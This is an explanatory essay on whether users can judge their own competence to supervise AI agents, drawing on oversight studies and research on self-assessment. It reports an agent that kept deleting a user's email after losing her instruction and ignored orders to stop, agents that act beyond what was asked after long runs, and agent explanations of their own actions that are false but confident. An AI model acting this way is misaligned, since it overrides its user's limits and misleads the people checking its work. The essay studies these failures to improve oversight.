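# Can people judge their own competence to supervise an AI agent?

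## What does supervising an AI agent require, and what would it mean to judge that ability well?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and acts through tools such as files, web browsers and accounts. An agent with access to an overfull mailbox can sort the messages and delete some, where a chatbot would offer advice. People use agents to write and change software, send mail and spend money. Agents make mistakes at all of these tasks, and a mistake may take effect before anyone knows about it. Most products leave users to decide how closely to supervise the agent.

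That arrangement assumes that users can judge their own oversight competence fairly well, meaning their ability to notice when an agent is going wrong on a given kind of task and to correct it in time. Recent studies of people working with agents help show whether they can, as does much older psychological research on how well people know their own abilities.

### Before, during and after the agent acts

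Suppose a user tells an agent to clear old mail out of a mailbox. The language model inside the agent turns the request into a plan, perhaps to delete everything over a year old from senders the user never answers. Software around the model then carries out the plan. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the space between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Errors can enter at either step. The plan above would also delete the yearly letter from an insurer, which many people need but nobody answers. A sound plan can also fail in execution if, for example, the agent misreads the format of a date. In Passi and Singh's terms, the user has delegated discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to do the job.

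Much of supervision happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. Some spent a long time on settings and standing instructions, while others kept the default settings. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Many drew up a plan with the agent or cut the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time, and one wrote the crucial lines of code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point. The owner of the mailbox could similarly give the agent access to only one folder, or ask it to list the messages it would delete before it deletes any.

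While the agent works, the user can watch its log or answer permission prompts, which are requests for approval before the agent takes an action. The developers rarely watched, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, and a short run leaves little to watch.

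The developers talked about checking the result more than any other form of supervision. For code, this means running tests and reading the "diff", a display of the lines that changed. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would later ask him how the code worked. Another, who was building throwaway prototypes, was content to let the agent "run wild". Review has to start again after each repair, since an agent told to fix one thing may alter others. With the mailbox, checking means looking through the bin, which helps only if the agent moved the messages there instead of permanently erasing them.

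The agent's design determines how much of this work falls to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. The paper's example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies the roles to the mailbox instead.

| Role of the user | Who plans and acts, and what control the user keeps | The mailbox |
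|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user works through the mail and asks the agent to summarise a long thread |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can edit the plan and take over at any time | The user keeps the personal mail and gives the agent the newsletters |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences; the user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent asks which newsletters still matter |
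| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action | A permission prompt appears before the agent empties the bin |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch | The user finds out afterwards what has gone |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Users also move between the roles. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a usage study in which experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted more often. But the product sets the starting point, and its maker can change it. Anthropic's *Auto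 mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company stopped using step-by-step approval as the default on most of its subscription plans after finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

Approving an AI agent's actions is demanding, even though it consists mostly of clicking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that to do it properly, the user has to assess the step at each prompt as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep in mind the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. A person who could supervise well while working alongside the agent may do badly when interrupted by a prompt every ten minutes.

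### What depends on the user and what on the product

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means having a realistic idea of what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it fails. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its final output. Control means being able to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools and data or by requiring confirmation for certain actions. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect or shut down the agent, or to undo what it did. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders had put most effort into intervention and some into control. Passi and Singh suggest that this is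 because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent did.

Knowledge, observation, control and intervention all depend partly on the product and its builders, but to different degrees. Knowledge depends most on the user, though users can learn only from what builders disclose and from experience. Observation requires a readable record and a user who understands it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a 7,230-word log for anyone who wanted to check how they reached the answer. Control depends mainly on the product, because users can choose only among the settings it offers. Intervention requires the user to act at the right time, using a stop function that works.

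In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more. In her own account, which Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, the agent lost her instruction during compaction. His page also shows her exchange with the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing, and by 6:03 she was ordering it in capital letters to stop, but it carried on. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*,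 reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts differ on the damage. A speaker quoted by Ahmed says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue called it a rookie mistake, and she was right that her knowledge fell short, because she had not foreseen that a bigger inbox could make the agent lose her instruction. Her observation was good, since she saw the trouble within minutes. Control failed because her limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If she had been able to let the agent read mail but not delete it, the limit would have held even after that sentence was lost. Intervention failed because the stop command did not work from where she was. Calling her an incompetent supervisor would blame her for at least one fault,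 and probably two, that lay in the software.

Passi and Singh warn that users in this position become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause. Mitchell and colleagues agree that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who have almost no means to carry it, and both groups want builders and employers to take on part of it. When measuring competence, a user's failure to notice an error is no evidence about that user if nobody could have noticed it from what was on the screen. A fair test therefore has to use a product that lets users notice errors and stop the agent.

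### What there is to judge

With the product's share set aside, what remains on the user's side is of three kinds.

The most obvious requirement is skill in the task itself. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory where researchers tested agents on ordinary analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant computing an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed the automatic check. Only a researcher who knew how the laboratory does such an analysis, and who looked at the steps, could see that the method was wrong. When an agent manages a mailbox, the owner usually knows best which messages matter, but when it writes a small program, the user may be unable to read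 the code at all.

Supervising an agent also requires knowing how agents fail, which skill in the task itself, such as accounting or biology, does not teach. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described becoming more familiar with what the agent tends to get wrong and what it almost always gets right. Another had learned that after half an hour or an hour of continuous work, the agent would start doing things he had never asked for. A third had found that about one in ten of the agent's explanations of its own actions was false but sounded as confident as the rest.

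A person's attention varies over the course of a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Passi and Singh's four conditions for supervision leave little room for such changes in attention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) includes self-control in its list, along with causal power, epistemic access (roughly, sufficient knowledge of the situation) and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) ties self-control to retaining attention. Intentions matter because even a capable user will not supervise well if they only want to be finished.

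Competence in this sense belongs to a person, a task and an agent together, so evidence of it becomes less reliable when any of them changes. In Yue's case the agent stayed the same, and a larger inbox was enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts rely too heavily on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer's general confidence is well earned, but it comes from a different task. An update to the agent can have a similar effect, because it may replace the failures a user has learned to expect with new ones. A user can therefore sensibly ask only whether they are good at supervising a particular agent on a particular kind of job, not whether they are good at supervising AI agents in general.

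### What it means to judge it well

People can judge their competence at two moments. Self-assessment is a person's overall judgment of how good they are at something, and a user draws on it when deciding what to delegate and in which role. Self-monitoring is a person's judgment, during the task, of whether a particular step or answer is right or is beyond their ability. The two judgments can differ, since a user who is modest about their overall ability may still be certain of each approval they give.

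Psychologists assess such judgments in several ways. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. As *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* explains, researchers can measure it by asking people to estimate their total score or to rate their confidence in each answer. Someone who believes they got 75% right, and did, is well calibrated. People show overestimation when they think they did better than they did. They show overplacement when they wrongly think they did better than others, which can happen without overestimation. For example, a user who correctly reports getting 14 answers out of 20 right may wrongly think most people got 10.

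Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from the general level of confidence, because a person can be very sure of everything or unsure of everything, and in either case their ratings don't show which answers are wrong.

Suppose, for example, that Ruth and Omar each review 20 actions that an agent took in a mailbox. For each action, they choose among several verdicts (let it stand, undo it, file the message elsewhere) and state how sure they are. Each is right on 14, an accuracy of 70%. Ruth says she is 90% sure every time, while Omar says he is 90% sure on his 14 correct verdicts and 40% sure on his 6 wrong ones.

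Ruth's average confidence is 90%, which is 20 points above her accuracy. Omar's is (14 × 90 + 6 × 40) / 20 = 75%, only 5 points above his. He is better calibrated on average, but his larger advantage is that his confidence is lower on the actions he gets wrong. Suppose both ask a colleague whenever their confidence is below 50%. Omar asks about all six of his errors and nothing else. Ruth never asks, so all six of hers go through. Telling Ruth that she is overconfident would not help much. If she lowered every rating to 70%, her average would match her accuracy, but she still would not know which six actions to ask about and could only have all 20 checked or none. Confidence was similarly flat across tasks among the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing agents, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal.

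Lena is a more realistic case than Omar. She is also right on 14 of 20 verdicts. She reports 90% confidence in 12 of her right verdicts and 2 of her wrong ones, and 40% in the other six. Her average confidence is 75%, the same as Omar's, so that measure can't distinguish them. Under the same rule, she also makes six requests, but only four of them catch errors. The other two are for verdicts that were right, and two of her errors go uncaught.

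Fleming and Lau recommend measures that detect this difference. One is the area under the "type 2 ROC curve", which plots how often a person is confident when right against how often they are confident when wrong. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Every pair is a tie for Ruth, so her area is 0.5, the value expected by chance. Omar's area is 1. Lena has 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs. The right verdict had the higher rating in 48 of them and 32 are ties, so her area is (48 + 16) / 84, or about 0.76.

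| Reviewer | Accuracy | Average confidence | Type 2 ROC area | Errors caught by asking below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 of 6 |
| Omar | 70% | 75% | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Lena | 70% | 75% | 0.76 | 4 of 6 |

All three have the same accuracy because comparing metacognitive sensitivity between people of unequal skill can mislead. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will seem to have more of it on an easy task than on a hard one. They also consider someone who performs at chance. That person's right answers are flukes, and nothing in their own thinking could distinguish them from the wrong ones. A user who cannot read code and approves changes to a program by guesswork is in that position. Such a user cannot work out which approvals to worry about through self-monitoring. Only self-assessment can help, and the user has to do it before the agent starts.

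## How accurately do people judge their own abilities?

A user who cannot judge each of an agent's steps has to rely on a general sense of their own ability at the job. Psychologists have compared such self-assessments with measured performance in thousands of studies of students, employees, athletes, doctors and others. Hardly any of these studies involve AI agents, so they provide only a starting estimate of how well users of agents judge their own ability.

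### How closely self-ratings follow performance

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combines 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, of how closely people's ratings of their own abilities correlate with outside measures such as tests, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The mean correlation was .29, on a scale where 0 would mean that self-ratings are no guide to who performs better and 1 would mean that performance rises exactly in step with self-rating. The correlation was highest for language skills, at .63. The others ranged from .09, for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, to .39.

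Later work has found nearly the same average correlation. Hubka (2015), in *The Capability to Align Estimated Performance with Actual Performance*, a master's thesis at the University of Sydney, pooled 24 studies in which healthy adults estimated how well they did at a task relative to other people. The correlation was .32, with a 95% confidence interval from .29 to .35. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their results on standard tests, using 115 samples and 36,833 participants, and found a correlation of .30. When they repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method, the results averaged .32. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Patzl and colleagues took their older studies from a previous meta-analysis, and Zell and Krizan's figure probably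 includes some of the same studies.

Self-ratings match performance more closely under some conditions than others. Zell and Krizan found a correlation of .28 between the two when people rated a specific skill and .18 when they rated a broad one. For example, basketball players can judge their free throws better than their athleticism, partly because people can define "athletic" by whatever sport they are good at. The correlation was also higher for simple tasks (.32) than for highly complex ones (.20), and for tasks with an objective score (.30) than for those another person had to evaluate (.22). This last difference may have little to do with self-knowledge, since a supervisor's evaluation contains errors of its own. Whether people rated themselves after the task (.29) or before it (.27) made almost no difference. Each of these comparisons rests on two to seven meta-analyses, and Zell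 and Krizan did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

They suggest that feedback largely explains why people judge their language skills more accurately than their nonverbal skills. Someone who speaks poor Italian finds out when the waiter brings the wrong dish, but someone who is bad at spotting lies may never find out, because liars don't confess. This explanation is plausible but untested, and there is only one meta-analysis behind each of the two results. The language result has held up fairly well. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people, reports a correlation of .466. That is lower than the earlier .63 but still far above the average for other abilities.

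Research on "situation awareness" comes closer to what a supervisor of an agent has to judge. The term means knowing what is happening in a changing environment, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and researchers have studied it in pilots, drivers, medical staff and control-room operators. Two ways to measure it are to freeze a simulation without warning and ask the operator what is happening, and to have operators rate their own awareness afterwards. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 systematic reviews, only one of which compared these two methods. That review found no significant correlation between them in most of the studies that
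 made the comparison. It suggests that the ratings reflect confidence and workload, and that people whose task turned out well rate their awareness more highly even if it was poor. An agent's user could easily make the same mistake and take a good result as proof of good supervision.

### What a correlation of .29 means for an "expert mode"

Suppose a product has an expert mode in which the agent asks for fewer approvals, and that it leaves the choice to the user. Suppose also that everyone who rates their oversight competence above the median chooses it, and nobody else does. If self-ratings and real competence are normally distributed together with correlation r, the share of those users who really are above the median is

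1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. After rescaling, the users form a round cloud of points. One line through the centre divides high self-raters from low ones, and a second divides high competence from low. When r is 0, the lines cross at a right angle, and exactly half of the high self-raters fall on the competent side. A positive correlation turns the second line towards the first by an angle of arcsin(r), which is about 17 degrees for r = .29. The competent part of the high self-raters' half-circle then grows from 90 degrees to 107, so 107/180, or 59%, of high self-raters fall on the competent side.

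| Correlation | Where it comes from | High self-raters who really are above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure chance | 50% |
| .09 | Nonverbal skills (Zell and Krizan) | 53% |
| .18 | Ratings of broad abilities (Zell and Krizan) | 56% |
| .29 | Mean of 22 meta-analyses (Zell and Krizan) | 59% |
| .466 | Language skills (the later meta-analysis) | 65% |
| .63 | Language skills (Zell and Krizan) | 72% |

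Out of 1,000 users, 500 would choose expert mode, and about 203 of them would be below the median in skill, compared with about 250 if the 500 were chosen at random. Even if only the most confident 10% of users chose the mode, about 30% of them would still be below the median. If using the mode safely required the skill of the top quarter of users, only about 32% of the original 500 would be skilled enough.

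*The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct measurement of something similar. In the study, 182 people took five short tests of attention, memory and arithmetic on a phone, half of them after being kept awake all night. After each test, they rated their performance from 1 to 9. Among rested participants, 59% of ratings fell on the same side of the median as the performance, compared with 55% among those who hadn't slept. The rested group's figure matches the calculated 59% partly by luck, since the ratings were coarse and participants weren't asked to compare themselves with others. The figure also varied between tests, from about two in three on a word-memory test to no better than chance on a reaction-time test.

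Tests measure ability imperfectly, which lowers their correlation with self-ratings. In the ten meta-analyses that gave both corrected and uncorrected figures, correcting for this raised the average correlation from .27 to .35, which would put the share at 61%. A more serious problem for a product is that a correlation reflects only how people rank, so it would be perfect even if every user overestimated their score by the same 20 points. *Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004), a review by Dunning, Heath and Suls of evidence from health, education and the workplace, concludes that people do tend to overrate themselves, and that other people's predictions about a person are sometimes more accurate than the person's own.

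Choosing expert mode is therefore weak evidence of expertise. In practice it is weaker than the calculation suggests, because people will also choose the mode out of impatience. That may not matter if the mode only hides some explanations or skips approval for changes the user can undo, but it matters a good deal if the mode lets the agent erase files or send money without asking. A product that has to rely on self-rating would do better to ask a narrow question, such as whether the user could find a wrong total in this spreadsheet, than to ask whether they are an advanced user.

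### Doctors

Despite years of training, doctors often misjudge their own competence, even though much of their continuing education assumes that they can identify what they need to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews 17 studies that compared the self-ratings of practising doctors, trainees and similar professionals with an outside measure. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship.

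In one of the studies that found an inverse relationship, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint and then injected a simulated knee. The more confident did somewhat worse (a correlation of −.25). In another study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they understood the terms of evidence-based medicine and then explained them to an interviewer who did not know their ratings. Their explanations rarely showed as much understanding as they had claimed, and never showed more. Some of the positive results came from narrow questions. For example, doctors who felt more comfortable about recognising smallpox were better at diagnosing it from case descriptions and photographs. More training or experience did not seem to change how accurate the self-assessments were. Several studies found that the least skilled and the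 most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately, though psychologists dispute what this pattern means.

The result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a correlation of .29, although it sounds worse. Many of the studies were small. One had only 24 trainees, and a study of that size would usually miss a correlation of .29. Zell and Krizan's figure for medical skills, from a different meta-analysis of 30 studies, is .22. Davis and colleagues also call the quality of the evidence suboptimal. Only one of the 17 studies reported that the outside assessor was unaware of the doctor's self-rating. Doctors therefore seem to be about as poor at judging their own abilities as other people, despite their training.

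### Knowing when to look something up

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, accept these findings but think the research has been measuring the wrong thing. A doctor can practise safely without knowing where they rank among colleagues. Patients need doctors who notice during a case that they have reached the limit of their knowledge, and who then slow down, look something up or refer the patient to someone else. People might be good at this kind of self-monitoring even if they are bad at rating themselves overall.

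In *Knowing When to Look It Up*, Eva and Regehr (2007) had participants answer general-knowledge questions on a computer. Participants typed their own answers and could put off any question they did not feel confident about. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, which questions participants avoided and which subjects they preferred when given a choice. They also used the traditional measure, asking participants to predict how many questions they would get right. Participants behaved as if they knew their limits. They took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, avoided questions they were likely to get wrong, and chose subjects in an order consistent with their accuracy.

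*Influences on medical students' self‐regulated learning after test completion* (Agrawal, Norman and Eva, 2012) describes a later experiment in which 67 medical students took a multiple-choice test. They were told to answer only the questions they felt confident about at first, and then go back to the rest. They got 71% right on the questions they answered first and 40% right on those they deferred. Their average confidence was 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones. The students could therefore partly tell which questions they would get wrong, but 29% of the answers they felt ready to give were still wrong.

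The pattern also appears when people have much more at stake. McConnell, Regehr and colleagues (2012), in *Self-monitoring and its relationship to medical knowledge*, analysed a national qualifying examination for doctors in Canada. Candidates spent longer on questions they first answered wrong, and were more likely to flag those questions for another look and to change their answers. These differences were larger among candidates who did well overall. McConnell and colleagues add that people in earlier trivia experiments could judge how they did on single questions but not their total score, as Eva and Regehr had proposed.

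In slides from the University of British Columbia's Centre for Health Education Scholarship (2021), Regehr answers people who feel sure that they know their own weaknesses. He notes that extreme examples are easy to find, since almost anyone knows that they could never play professional football. Similarly, a user of an AI agent can easily tell that they aren't competent to check a program in a language they have never seen. It is harder for them to judge their competence when a spreadsheet looks familiar but contains a formula they only half understand.

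Eva and Regehr's argument is encouraging for people who supervise agents, but only part of it applies to them. Exam candidates are given explicit questions and have to produce answers, and the hesitation that warns them of a possible mistake comes from searching their own memory. An agent's user receives finished work, so they have to notice for themselves that it raises a question, and they may never do the searching that would have made them hesitate. Permission prompts do give the user a question to answer, but it is often only whether the agent may run a command, when any doubts they had would be about the plan behind it. Users would have a better basis for self-monitoring if they first wrote down what they expected the agent to do, or attempted a small part of the job themselves.

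### When confidence becomes accurate

Some people are very well calibrated. Weather forecasters are the standard example. When experienced forecasters put the chance of rain at 70%, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. Their work gives them unusually good conditions for learning calibration. They give a number, find out within a day whether it rained, and repeat the same kind of problem the next day. The outcome is unambiguous, and they learn it whichever way they forecast, so they discover their mistaken predictions of sunshine as reliably as their mistaken predictions of rain.

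Calibration also depends on task difficulty. In the "hard–easy effect", people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The pattern reverses when people compare themselves with others. They tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and worse than average at hard ones, such as sculpting a figure from clay. They seem to think mainly about their own performance and forget that the task is just as easy or hard for everyone else. A person can therefore believe they are below average at a hard task and still overestimate how often they get it right.

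Psychologists disagree about how much of the hard–easy effect is real. Part of it comes from the scale itself, because someone who gets every question right can't be overconfident and someone who gets every question wrong can't be underconfident. Peter Juslin and colleagues argued in 2000 that the effect almost disappears after correcting for this and related statistical problems. Juslin had earlier argued that people are well calibrated when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment instead of picking tricky ones.

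For agents, both views lead to much the same warning. A user's confidence may be accurate for the jobs they usually hand over but wrong for an unusual selection, such as a harder set of jobs. Someone who is right 95% of the time about newsletters may feel nearly as sure when the agent moves on to tax documents, where they might be right 60% of the time. Because of the reversal in comparisons, if expert mode asks users whether they are more skilled than most, too many will turn it on where supervision is easy, and some able people will leave it off where supervision is hard.

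Some jobs give an agent's user more of the forecaster's advantages than others. A developer who asks for small changes and runs good tests learns within minutes, many times a day, whether the code works. The owner of a mailbox may not notice for a year that the insurer's letter is missing. Feedback is often unclear as well as late. Agents can leave silent defects, errors that no failed test or warning reveals, and the user will count such a job as a success. The fruit-fly analysis that passed its automatic check had such a defect, and a less careful researcher would have come away from it more confident.

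Repetition is the only condition that agents provide in abundance, but an update to the agent can make old experience misleading. The feedback is also one-sided. Users usually never find out whether a deletion they refused would have been harmless, and they find out about one they allowed only if something turns up missing. The usual prompt also has no place for users to say how sure they are. Someone who is 55% sure clicks the same button as someone who is 99% sure, so even when the outcome becomes known, neither has a record of their confidence to compare it with.

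## Are the least competent the most overconfident?

The correlation of about .3 between self-ratings and performance is an average over everybody, so people who are bad at a task might misjudge themselves much more than people who are good at it. If they do, letting users decide how closely to supervise an agent would work worst for those who most need protection. Many people take it as established that the less competent misjudge themselves more, and call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, but two economists now think the reverse is true. Low scorers do overestimate themselves more than high scorers in study after study, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about what causes this pattern.

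### Humour, logic and grammar

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell undergraduates short tests and asked them how they had done. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score depended on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then estimated their own ability to recognise what is funny as a percentile, where 50 is average. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. The top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

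Humour is partly a matter of taste, so the next two studies used questions with right answers. In one, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school entrance test. In the other, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions. Both groups also guessed how many they had got right.

| Test | Group | Percentile on the test: actual | Percentile: guessed | Questions right out of 20: actual | Questions right: guessed |
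|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic | Top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar | Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar | Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

In logic, students in the bottom quarter estimated their own scores slightly higher than students in the top quarter did, although they got about seven fewer answers right. The bottom quarter had only 11 students for logic and 17 for grammar.

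Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" because the skill they lack is also the one they would need to notice their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, then reread the sentence and find nothing wrong. In this account, the high scorers judged their own answers fairly well but were modest because they assumed their classmates had found the questions just as easy.

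Supervising an agent means judging its work, so a user who can't recognise an error fails at the task and, for the same reason, never learns of the failure. With many other abilities, performing and judging are separate skills. For example, a person who sings out of tune may still hear that they are doing so.

A second part of the grammar study comes close to this situation. Four to six weeks after the test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to grade five classmates' answers. The weak students' grades had an average correlation of .37 with the true scores, compared with .66 for the strong students. The weak students' errors added up to 17.4 questions over the five tests, and the strong students' to 9.2. Luck on the original test can't explain that gap, since the grading was a separate task. After seeing other people's work, the strong students also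 raised their estimates of their own rank, but the weak students did not lower theirs. If the same holds for agents, a weak reviewer can look at a lot of better work without realising that they couldn't have produced or checked it. But only 36 students took part, and grading badly is not the same as being overconfident.

### How the pattern can arise without any difference in insight

Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they did better than 65% of the others. The bottom quarter's true average is the 12.5th percentile, so they overestimate by 52.5 points. The top quarter's true average is the 87.5th percentile, so they underestimate by 22.5 points. No one in this example, including the high scorers, has any idea how they did. Yet their errors are similar to those in the logic study, where the bottom quarter guessed 50 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low.

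Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). Kruger and Dunning had already accepted that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to come with less extreme guesses, made some overestimation at the bottom almost inevitable. But they pointed out that regression alone should produce equally large errors at the top, where the errors were smaller. Krueger and Mueller answered that most people also think they are better than average, which pushes every guess upwards, adding to the error at the bottom and cancelling some of it at the top. In their replication, this asymmetry disappeared once they removed either regression or the general optimism, and they found no evidence that metacognitive skill explained the pattern.

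Kruger and Dunning's own grammar test results fit this account. Students overestimated their scores by 1.9 questions on average. Subtracting 1.9 from every student's guess leaves the bottom quarter's guesses 1.8 too high and the top quarter's 1.4 too low, so the remaining errors are nearly symmetrical.

Luck can produce a similar pattern among people who know their own ability perfectly. Suppose 1,000 people have identical knowledge, and each has a 60% chance of getting any one of 20 questions right. They all expect to score about 12. By chance alone, the bottom quarter will average about 9 and the top quarter about 15, so the bottom quarter will seem to overestimate their scores by about 3 questions and the top quarter to underestimate theirs by the same amount. A chart that sorts people by score therefore can't show whether they know their ability perfectly or have no idea how well they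 performed.

Task difficulty also affects which group misjudges its rank the most. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, argued that good and bad performers are about equally poor at judging their rank, and that both tend to feel above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. If the shared guess in the first example falls from the 65th percentile to the 35th, the bottom quarter's guess is only 22.5 points too high, while the top quarter's is 52.5 points too low, so the top quarter now has the larger error. Burson and colleagues found that on hard tasks the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst. Among people supervising an agent, the group with the largest error could therefore change with the task, even if nobody's insight has changed.

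The limits of the grading scale may also contribute to the effect. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 has much more room to guess too low than too high. Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, built a model from this idea and applied it to 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their exam grades and earned a bonus point for coming within three points. In the model, each prediction is the true grade plus random error, cut off near 0 and 100. They conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact. However, the version of the model that fits the data closely assumes random errors of about 30 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13. With errors that small and an average grade of about 40, the limits of the scale would affect few students. These limits probably explain some of the error among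 the very best and very worst scorers, but little of it elsewhere.

### What survives the corrections

Defenders of the original explanation have tried to remove the effect of luck. One method uses one test to sort people by skill and another to measure how far they overestimate themselves, so that a bad day can't both put someone in the bottom group and inflate their error. Another method estimates how unreliable the test is and corrects for it statistically. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), a group that included both Dunning and Kruger, made such corrections and also studied people in more realistic settings. They concluded that the dual burden still explained the results best. A reply to critics in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the effect shrinks somewhat after correction but doesn't disappear.

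These results answer the objection about luck, but not the example in which everyone guesses the 65th percentile. Even with a perfectly reliable test, where luck plays no part, the bottom quarter in that example would overestimate their percentile by an average of 52.5 points. The corrections therefore support the claim that less able people overestimate themselves more, but don't show whether they also have less insight into their mistakes.

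Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for more specific signs of poor insight by running two tests on a plot of people's estimates of their ability against their measured ability. If less able people know less about their own ability, their estimates should be more scattered around the trend line than those of able people. The line should also bend, because estimates would barely follow ability at the low end and follow it more closely at the high end. A straight line with even scatter would mean that people at every level judge themselves about equally well. In a sample from the general community, Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

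A study can easily miss a slight bend, though, unless it has thousands of participants. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) calculated that they would need about 4,000 people per study for a little over an 80% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for.

### Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's model

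Jansen and colleagues treat a person estimating their own score as a statistician who combines a prior, which is what the person already believed about their ability, with their impression of how each question went.

Prior expectations alone can lead low scorers to overestimate their scores and high scorers to underestimate theirs. Suppose two people both expect to get 12 questions right out of 20, and both give equal weight to that expectation and to the evidence of the test. One gets 6 right and estimates 9, which is 3 too high. The other gets 18 right and estimates 15, which is 3 too low. They make these errors even though both know exactly which answers were right and neither has reasoned badly.

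Impressions of single answers can also be wrong, and the model gives the probability of such a mistake the symbol ε. If p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, the chance that they believe they answered it correctly is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term covers right answers that the person recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers that they mistake for right. p comes from a standard formula in educational testing, p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), where θ is the person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. An adjustment allows for lucky guesses among the five options.

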